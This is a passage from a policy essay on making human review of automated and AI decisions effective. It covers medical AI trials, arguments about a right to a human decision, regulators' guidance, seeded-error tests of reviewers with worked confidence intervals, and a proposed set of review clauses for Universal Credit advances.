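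These averages combine studies that differ greatly, and the comparison with the better performer rests on only 171 of the newer analysis's 1,955 results. Medicine has counterexamples. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, health professionals gave high scores to about 85% of the intensive care explanations that a doctor had revised from an AI draft, compared with 65% of those written by doctors alone and 53% of those written by AI alone. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors with AI did not perform significantly differently from the AI alone.

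The way people and AI share the work seems to matter. In the newer analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a review of 52 healthcare studies in which clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI handed the case to the other. Neither finding proves that the arrangement caused the improvement, but both are reasons not to treat "human in the loop" as a single method with a single result.

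The JAMA argument is therefore strongest against review by a doctor who sees the same record as a more accurate AI and may freely overrule it. It is much weaker against review by a doctor who examines the patient, handles a different part of the work, or can request a second look at a case but cannot change the AI's answer alone.

### From test cases to patients

AMIE's results were less impressive with real patients than in simulations. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had it interview 100 people before urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic. Evaluators who didn't know which plans were AMIE's rated its diagnoses and treatment plans about as highly as the doctors' overall, but found the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective. The doctors could read AMIE's conversations and also saw the patients,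 so the study did not compare AI alone with doctors alone. The clinic excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints.

A trial in Kenya offers some evidence for both sides. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 52 of 103 clinicians to receive a language model that checked their work. Experts who examined 1,000 of its most serious alerts judged about 92% of the advice to be safe and appropriate, or mostly so. The clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of these cases, and the experts judged 71.6% of the clinicians' responses unjustified. Emanuel and colleagues would predict these results.

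In the trial, the AI improved clinicians' notes, diagnoses and treatment plans, but treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the AI and 2.0% of the others, with no significant difference after adjustment. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* cites the trial as a warning that better scores on medical tasks need not produce healthier patients. Clinicians who ignored good advice may have prevented patients from benefiting, or most patients may have recovered regardless of their care. The trial's results can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because no patients received care from the AI alone.

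Emanuel agrees that AI needs more testing in real clinics. He told Southwick that such testing is hard to arrange because the rules on approval, liability and payment are all written on the assumption that a doctor is involved. Southwick also quotes the cardiologist Eric Topol, who objects that the claim "remains unproven" until someone does the tests.

### Rare failures that many patients share

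If a model is wrong about a drug, it repeats the mistake in every clinic that uses it, whereas a doctor who is wrong harms only her own patients. A model that gives dangerous advice in one case in 5,000 and handles a million cases a year endangers 200 people a year. At that rate, the 4,693 patients in the AI group of the Kenyan trial would on average have included about one such case, and nobody could have distinguished it from bad luck. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths could take more than 100,000 patients.

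We can learn even less from small trials. In a Boston trial, doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one. But even if 3% of conversations needed stopping, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing none in 100.

This is a good objection to removing doctors after a few successful trials. It is a less convincing defence of having a doctor approve each case, because people are particularly bad at noticing rare errors, and a doctor who sees one strange result can't tell that 200 other patients received the same advice. Someone who compares results across many clinics is more likely to notice the problem. A second AI may not help much as a check if it makes the same mistakes as the first, a possibility Vaccaro and colleagues raise about the models that screened studies for their analysis. But once somebody finds the fault in a shared model, the developer can correct it everywhere,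 which is impossible with a belief held by thousands of doctors.

Doctors also have responsibilities that accuracy figures don't measure. The AMA's framework, quoted by Southwick, makes them responsible for decisions that reflect each patient's "unique circumstances, preferences, and goals". A patient choosing between a longer life and a more comfortable one may want to discuss the choice with another person, however good the software's prognosis is. That is a reason for doctors to talk to patients, but they can do so without being able to change a diagnosis that the AI is more likely to get right.

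### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) examines four possible grounds for giving people a general right to have a human make government decisions about them: accuracy, the person's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the worry that machines neither reason nor consider individuals, and wider effects on society. Huq concludes that none of them justifies such a right.

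Huq notes that American constitutional law doesn't promise each person a correct decision, only a process that keeps the overall risk of error acceptable. Machines often make fewer false positives and false negatives than human officials, and having a more error-prone official decide instead doesn't cure a machine's bias. Refusing a good tool can also do harm. After public pressure, Flint, Michigan, stopped using an effective model for finding dangerous water pipes, and then found far fewer of them.

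Huq also doubts the argument from dignity, pointing out that a claimant may find it humiliating to have a powerful stranger go through her failings and rank her within minutes, perhaps with prejudice, and that an impersonal machine could spare her this. The point is plausible, but Huq is comparing the machine with hurried officials, and better working conditions would change the comparison.

Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that accounts for due process, privacy and equality, rather than a right to a human decision. Governments should not use machines where nothing measurable predicts what they want to know, or where the decision requires a moral judgement. In *A Right to a Better Decision*, Cary Coglianese supports this approach and says it requires thorough testing and repeated audits. Coglianese adds that many people may prefer an automated system to waiting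 years for a hearing.

However, calibration describes a model's predictions across a group, so a lender's model can be well calibrated and still be wrong about an applicant whose file contains a stranger's missed payment. The due process part of the right Huq proposes could cover her, but only if it lets her submit her bank statements and get a new decision. A machine might be able to handle such a request, but it would be less suited to a claimant who accepts that the rule applies to her and asks for mercy.

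Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object to the common argument that machines should replace human judgement because it is flawed. They argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations. Huq concedes part of this by making an exception for moral judgements, but leaves open how many decisions involve one. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the existing European right has failed in every respect, from making decisions accurate to protecting dignity. Adam-Prassl proposes involving people "before, after, and above the loop", so that they set the terms of automated decisions and can contest them.

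### What each alternative can do

The table compares the alternatives on the four tests of adequacy.

| Safeguard | Fewer wrong outcomes | A real chance to contest | Clear responsibility | Respect for the affected person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public approval before use | Yes, if the evidence is good | Over the system, but not over one's own case | Yes, for agency leaders | Partly, as a member of the public |
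| Trials before deployment | Yes for common errors, poorly for rare ones | No | Partly, if someone must sign off the result | No |
| Monitoring of outcomes | Yes for later cases, where outcomes are visible | Only if it leads the organisation to reopen old cases | Partly, if someone must act on the findings | No |
| Liability | Partly, by giving organisations a reason to take care | Yes, but late and for few people | Yes, if the law names who pays | Partly, if a court hears her |
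| Refusing deployment | Only if the existing process is better | Whatever the existing process allows | Yes, for whoever refuses | Whatever the existing process provides |

The most informative trial would compare people alone, AI alone and both together, but few studies do this. Such a trial would also have to be quick. The Kenyan researchers enrolled patients between April and July 2025 and published in June 2026, by which time developers had released much stronger models. An organisation that changes models every few months can't repeat a full trial each time, so it has to rely partly on monitoring.

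Researchers at UC San Diego proposed in 2024 that regulators should judge medical AI by what happens to patients. Few studies measure this. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 140 studies and found that they usually assessed short-term performance on a task. Monitoring is even harder for lenders, because they learn only whether the applicants they approve repay. A lender could approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse and see how many repay, though it would lose money on some of these loans. A court could not responsibly run the same test by releasing defendants it considers dangerous.

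Liability makes the organisation pay for harm, so it has a reason to run the trials and the monitoring. But it only works if injured people discover the mistake and can afford to sue, and few would sue over a £570 advance. Liability can also discourage the use of good tools. As MedTech Dive explains, doctors are legally safest when they follow standard care, so they may use AI only to confirm what they had already decided, and lose the benefit when its advice is better. Spreading responsibility too widely doesn't help either. Stanford Medicine (2025) describes a report that calls for developers, clinicians, regulators and patients all to be involved throughout a tool's life. This is sensible for finding problems, but an injured patient would still need to know whom to sue.

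Refusing deployment is the only adequate response to a system that would be unjust even if it were accurate. It is often also the best response when a system fails its pilot, as in Amsterdam, but it doesn't help people who are treated badly under the old process.

Public approval, trials and monitoring check whole systems, but an applicant can still lose a loan because of a false record in a system that passes all three. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) therefore argues for an individual right to contest AI decisions in addition to rules for whole systems. The applicant may not need a human reviewer if the lender's process can accept her evidence and correct the score automatically, but she will need one if it rejects genuine evidence.

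## What a substantive version would demand

Three European data protection authorities have tried to describe what human reviewers need. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (May 2026) gives EU institutions about 40 boxes to tick. The Dutch authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025) contains dozens of questions about an organisation's staff, software and procedures. Britain's ICO lists five criteria in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), which is a draft. In mid-November, ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the regulator's guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

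These documents contain good advice but few requirements definite enough for an inspector to find that an organisation has failed them. The EDPS does not intend its checklist for formal compliance checks, and the Dutch authority says its tool is not a checklist. As an example of meaningful involvement, the ICO describes a manager who reviews data from the clocking-in system before warning an employee about lateness, but it doesn't say what the manager has to look at or for how long.

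### What makes a reviewer effective

The EDPS builds on a definition by Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They take the main aim of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person can do this reliably only if she has four things:

- Causal power: she can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button is only a "pseudo-option".
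- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and what she could do about it.
- Self-control: she can choose any available action and carry it out. An exhausted reviewer may lack self-control, as may one whose job is too dull for a normal person to stay attentive.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

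On this account, a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control. So an employer that denies its reviewer any of these can't fairly blame her for the system's mistakes.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is enough, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool require different amounts. That makes sense for a general definition, but an inspector has to set a specific threshold.

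### Six clauses for review

The table turns the regulators' advice into clauses and matches each to the conditions it mainly supports.

| Clause | What the organisation must do | What an inspector checks | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Hold every refusal until a reviewer has recorded a decision | Whether any refusal went out before the reviewer's entry in the log | Causal power |
| Authority | Let the reviewer change the result, get missing information and halt the system | How much longer it takes to override a test case than to approve it, and what followed each halt | Causal power |
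| Training | Test reviewers on past cases the system got wrong, before they start and every year | The test cases and scores | Epistemic access |
| Time | Measure how long a careful review takes and limit daily caseloads accordingly | Time spent per case, especially on the busiest days | Epistemic access, self-control |
| Incentives | Set no targets for agreement, refusals or savings, and check approvals as often as overrides | Appraisal forms, bonus rules and managers' instructions | Fitting intentions |
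| Protection | Punish nobody for an honest, reasoned override or halt | What happened to the careers of reviewers who disagreed | Self-control, fitting intentions |

The ICO draft requires a person to review each decision before the organisation applies it. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions would have no human involvement. The EDPS checklist recommends sampling, for example 10% of decision logs, but only to audit the process after reviewers have done their work.

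The Dutch tool gives an example of a reviewer who has formal authority but doesn't know how to use it. A manager receives an automated alert about an underperforming employee and sees at once that it concerns the wrong person, but nobody has explained how to correct the system. An inspector who asked whether the manager could override the alert would probably be told yes, but asking the manager to correct a test case would reveal the problem. The EDPS also wants reviewers to have "stop-the-line" authority, which would let them halt the whole system without risk of reprisal if they suspect a systematic fault.

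The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says no single figure for review time suits every decision, while the EDPS wants a maximum workload per shift. An organisation can satisfy both by working out its own figure.

The EDPS wants organisations to record every override. But Sterz and colleagues warn that a reviewer who has to file a report after each override may stop overriding, especially if her reasons are hard to put into words. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests requiring a documented reason for agreement as well. If agreeing and overriding each take two sentences to justify, the reviewer no longer saves work by agreeing. Auditors can then sample the approvals and check whether the reasons refer to anything in the file.

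Employers can also make the work satisfying and motivating. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that reviewers are then more likely to want to be effective. Job satisfaction is harder to inspect than a bonus scheme, though high staff turnover would be a warning sign.

### Disclosure with a reader and a deadline

A transparency duty can be tested once it specifies who will read the information, what they need to decide, when they will get it, how the organisation will know they understand it, and who must respond to them.

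| Reader | Decision the information must support | Comprehension test | Deadline | Who must answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected person | Whether to contest the decision, and on what grounds | Most people in a similar position can find a mistake in a sample letter and say how to correct it | With the decision | Someone who can reverse it, within a fixed number of days |
| Reviewer | Whether to accept this output | She can say where the system does worst | Before her first case, and after every update | A technical specialist, before the decision takes effect |
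| Outside expert | Whether to let the system keep running | An independent statistician can reproduce the published error rates | Before launch, then yearly | The organisation's head, in public |

The test for affected people could be simple. The lender might write a sample refusal letter that lists a missed payment, give it to 50 people along with bank statements showing no missed payment, and ask them what is wrong and where they would send the evidence. If 40 answer both questions correctly, the success rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. A sample of 50 gives an imprecise estimate, but it is large enough to reject a letter that most people misunderstand. People who can't act on any letter need a representative, as the Idaho court recognised.

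The deadline matters because regulators work slowly. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* describes a case that began when 171 French drivers complained. Uber had automatically deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had not told them enough about this. The incidents happened between 2018 and 2022, the board reported the fine in October 2026, and Uber has appealed. The fine may deter other companies, but drivers who had lost their income needed an answer within days.

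### Testing reviewers with known mistakes

A reviewer can have good working conditions and still miss most errors. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. Organisations usually don't know which of their decisions were wrong, but they can place known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real cases and count how many the reviewer corrects.

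Suppose a lender plants 100 wrong outputs among a reviewer's cases over a year and she corrects 70. Her measured detection rate is 70%, but she might have done better or worse with a different 100. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 60% to 78%. If she had corrected 14 out of 20, it would be 48% to 85%, which is too wide to be much use. If she had corrected 280 out of 400, it would be 65% to 74%.

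A reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error, so the lender also needs to measure how often she overrides correct outputs. It can do this with real outputs that experienced colleagues have separately confirmed as correct. If she changes 20 out of 1,000, her false override rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.3% to 3.1%.

If the system gets 5% of 10,000 decisions wrong, this reviewer removes 350 errors and adds 190. At the worse end of both intervals, she would remove about 300 and add about 295, so the lender can be fairly confident that her review removes more errors than it adds. For this calculation, the lender also has to estimate the system's error rate by having experts examine a random sample of outputs.

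This suggests that review should pass if it still reduces harm at the worse end of both intervals, a test that doesn't depend on a national figure. Suppose the lender reviews only refusals, 5% of which are wrong, and considers a wrongful refusal four times as bad as a wrongful loan. If the reviewer catches 70% of the wrongful refusals, review reduces harm as long as she wrongly reverses less than about 15% of the correct refusals. If the two errors were equally bad, the limit would be 3.7%.

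The EDPS checklist calls for more than one person to review high-stakes decisions independently, with a procedure for settling disagreements. The procedure has a large effect. The table assumes that each reviewer catches 70% of errors and wrongly overrides 2% of correct outputs, and that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated.

| Arrangement | Errors removed | Errors added | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
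| One reviewer | 350 | 190 | 160 |
| Two reviewers, either can override | 455 | 376 | 79 |
| Two reviewers, both must agree to override | 245 | 4 | 241 |
| Two reviewers, and a third if they disagree | 392 | 11 | 381 |

Letting either reviewer override the AI catches the most errors but gives only half the overall benefit of a single reviewer. Adding a third reviewer works best, and that person would be needed in only about 580 of the 10,000 cases. The gain from real reviewers will be smaller, because people with the same training and the same incomplete file tend to make the same mistakes.

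### What planted errors can miss

Airports have for years tested screeners with Threat Image Projection, software that adds fictional weapons and other threats to x-ray images at unpredictable moments, then tells the screener whether she caught them. The European Data Protection Supervisor recommends similar exercises for people who oversee automated decisions, because they become less vigilant when real errors are rare. The feedback also helps them learn.

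Projected images test only whether a screener notices something on her screen. Testing the whole checkpoint can reveal failures elsewhere. In 2015, undercover American officials reportedly got mock weapons and explosives through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests. In one, a pat-down missed a fake explosive taped to an official's back.

*Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, so organisations should plant some errors before the step that selects cases for review. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) similarly proposes that leading AI developers measure the share of planted flaws that get past both their AI monitors and their human reviewers.

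*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated American food aid reviews in which staff checked cases that AI had flagged. When staff corrected 60% of the real errors in those cases, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target. When they corrected all of them, 21 did. When they corrected 60% and ordinary review also covered some unflagged cases, 24 did. On these assumptions, reviewing some cases the AI hadn't flagged helped more than correcting every error in the ones it had, which suggests how much the selection step can matter.

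Planted errors can also make reviewers look better than they are. If 1% of real outputs are wrong and the organisation plants one more error per 100 cases, reviewers see errors about twice as often as usual and may be more alert. Planted errors are also limited to the kinds somebody has thought of. Michigan's fraud investigators might have done well on a test of arithmetic mistakes while still approving cases in which wages had been wrongly averaged. Successful complaints and appeals are a good source of more realistic test cases.

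Results from one system may not apply to another. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) found that even untrained people caught some of the false matches made by commercial face recognition software. But their detection rate fell by more than half at the strictest setting, where the software made fewer false matches and the remaining ones were harder to detect. The detection rate also varied between algorithms of similar accuracy. An organisation should therefore test its reviewers on the system they use, and again whenever it changes the model or threshold.

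### Dropping a review that fails

*Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023) proposed making tests of human oversight compulsory under the EU's AI Act. For each high-risk use, the tests would establish whether people can judge the system's advice and overrule it when necessary. The simplest tests would compare outcomes with and without human oversight. If people failed to prevent harm or added to it, the law should not rely on them. The final act requires overseers to be capable but does not require such tests.

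Walter also recommends telling reviewers how their past decisions turned out. In an experiment by Biermann and colleagues, an explanation of a biased algorithm helped more participants notice the bias but did not improve their decisions on average. Feedback improved both their detection of the bias and their decisions. That result is another reason to tell reviewers which planted errors they missed.

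An article in The Parliament Magazine calls for randomised controlled trials as part of the checks on high-risk systems. It also proposes that an organisation should not use a system in its current form if people can't prevent its biases.

If the law only told organisations not to rely on a reviewer who fails, a company could remove the reviewer and let a poor system refuse people by itself. A better rule would require an organisation to show that the system meets the required standard on its own before dropping a failed review. Affected people would still need a way to contest the system's decisions.

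### A requirement for Universal Credit advances

DWP's advances model needs a slightly different test because the employee never sees a recommendation to override. The department should measure how often employees refuse honest requests and how often they pay fraudulent ones. It already mixes randomly chosen low-risk requests with the model's referrals, so employees would find it hard to spot planted requests. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also recommends such mixing.

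For people like the 58-year-old claimant, a requirement could read as follows. The numbers are illustrative, and the department would have to justify its own.

1. An employee decides every referred request before any refusal takes effect, normally by the end of the next working day.
2. If she would refuse the request, a colleague who doesn't know her decision reviews it separately. A third employee settles any disagreement.
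3. Employees may contact claimants and employers for missing information. An employee who suspects a systematic fault may suspend the model's referrals for one working day while a named official investigates. Other fraud controls continue.
4. The department times careful reviews of closed cases, publishes the average, and limits caseloads so that employees have at least that long for each request.
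5. Before starting, and every year afterwards, each employee decides 50 closed cases, including some that staff originally got wrong. She then sees the correct answers.
6. Managers set no targets for refusals or savings, and check as many approvals as refusals.
7. No employee faces discipline for suspending the model in good faith, or for a decision she honestly explained at the time, unless she ignored clear evidence.
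8. Each refusal letter gives the main reason, the recorded facts behind it, and a simple way to send evidence. An employee who took no part in the refusal replies within two working days and can pay the advance.
9. Before using a new letter, the department tests it on 50 people who have claimed benefits. At least 40 must find a planted mistake and know how to correct it.
10. Each year, outside testers add 400 invented honest requests and 200 invented fraudulent ones to employees' queues, and send others through the model. The department publishes how many of each kind its staff decided wrongly. The tests never affect a real claimant.
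11. If staff refuse more honest requests than a limit the department has published in advance, it stops refusing referred requests until it has fixed the problem and passed a new test.

If employees refused 20 of the 400 honest requests, the wrongful refusal rate would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.3% to 7.6%. The department could publish this rate without revealing its threshold or the data behind a score, so fraudsters would learn little from it. The second employee would also protect claimants at a stage where the law gives them no appeal to a tribunal.

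Clause 11 is the most debatable. During a suspension, the department would pay some fraudulent requests, and a minister might reasonably prefer to have senior staff decide all the requests. That would be an acceptable substitute if the senior staff had passed the same test.

### Cost and small organisations

The extra checks would be cheap for this model. Staff rejected about 7,000 of its referrals over three years, or about 2,300 a year. At 20 minutes each, second reviews of these would take about 780 hours a year. Reviewing 600 invented requests for ten minutes each would add 100 hours. The total is a little more than half of one full-time job and would cost about £26,000 a year at £30 an hour. The model saved up to £1.7 million a year. Writing the test cases and slowing down the first reviews would add to the cost, but the department hasn't published the figures needed to estimate how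 much.

The cost would be far higher for an insurer that refuses millions of claims. The insurer could reduce it by refusing fewer claims, or by reserving full review for refusals that would do serious harm. In its *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), the ICO makes a preliminary judgement that the benefits of its guidance will outweigh the costs, but that guidance demands much less than substantive safeguards would.

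Small organisations lack the cases, as well as the money, to test their reviewers reliably. A housing charity that makes 30 decisions a year can't hide 100 planted errors among them. If it planted ten and its reviewers caught seven, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate would run from 40% to 89%. Developers could instead run shared tests for all their small customers, with reviewers from each taking part. The charity would still have to give its reviewers enough time and authority, but this costs less when there are few cases.

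Most small firms would not be affected yet. According to the ICO, about 1% of British businesses that handle digital personal data reported making automated decisions in 2024, compared with 10% of large ones. These figures understate how many firms use such tools, because many call their systems "decision support" if a person is involved, which is another reason to test what that person contributes. It would be a mistake to exempt firms based only on their size, since being wrongly refused a tenancy does no less harm when the landlord is small.

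### Gaming the tests and ticking the boxes

Any organisation that has to publish a detection rate will be tempted to raise the rate without improving the review. It could plant obvious mistakes, warn staff when a test is coming, or encourage them to reject anything unusual. Outside testers make the first two harder, and the false override rate exposes the third. A regulator could also compare the planted errors with those found on appeal. If reviewers catch 95% of the planted errors but successful appeals keep revealing a kind of error that the tests leave out, the tests are too easy.

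Reviewers with poor individual results should first get training, but a reviewer who keeps failing can't go on making decisions about people's income. The organisation should be able to move her to other work without treating an honest mistake as misconduct.

The clauses could also become another document that nobody reads. For example, an organisation could tick the box on the EDPS checklist for defining performance indicators, such as an error detection rate, even if it detected only 10% of errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) favours indicators that make failure visible, such as an operator's override rate compared with the machine's measured error rate.

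The best way to keep transparency from becoming mere paperwork is to publish fewer documents. One page could give the detection rate, the false override rate, the typical review time, the number of times staff halted the system and what happened next. Organisations could keep the policies behind these figures on file for inspectors. The EDPS supports publishing the results of tests of human oversight. Publishing them would also help journalists and campaigners ask about organisations that publish nothing.

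Detailed clauses can still distract people from whether the decision itself is ethical. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns of tunnel vision, where an organisation works through every question about its reviewers but misses that the decision is unethical.

### When an organisation cannot meet the conditions

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes that where there is too little time for a competent review, people set limits in advance on what the system may do alone, as they do for a car's emergency braking. For example, a bank could let software freeze a suspicious payment for an hour but not close the customer's account.

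If an organisation has time but not enough staff, it can restrict what the AI does. It might let the AI approve straightforward requests and have people decide the rest without the AI's advice. It can also make fewer adverse decisions, or wait until it has hired and trained enough reviewers. Asking reviewers to get through the same caseload faster would defeat the purpose of human review.

The EDPS says that a system reviewers often have to correct has design deficiencies and should not go into use until the developer has dealt with the risks. This seems right for serious errors, though a tool that often needs small corrections might still save a caseworker time. The organisation should compare the tool with the process it would replace, and decide whether to use it through the kind of public or institutional approval that Green recommends.

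A statute may require a reviewer even when tests show that she adds nothing. The organisation should then report the test results to the regulator and rely on safeguards that it can show to work. Its letters should also stop describing her signature as protection for the claimant, who might otherwise decide not to send evidence that would change the decision.
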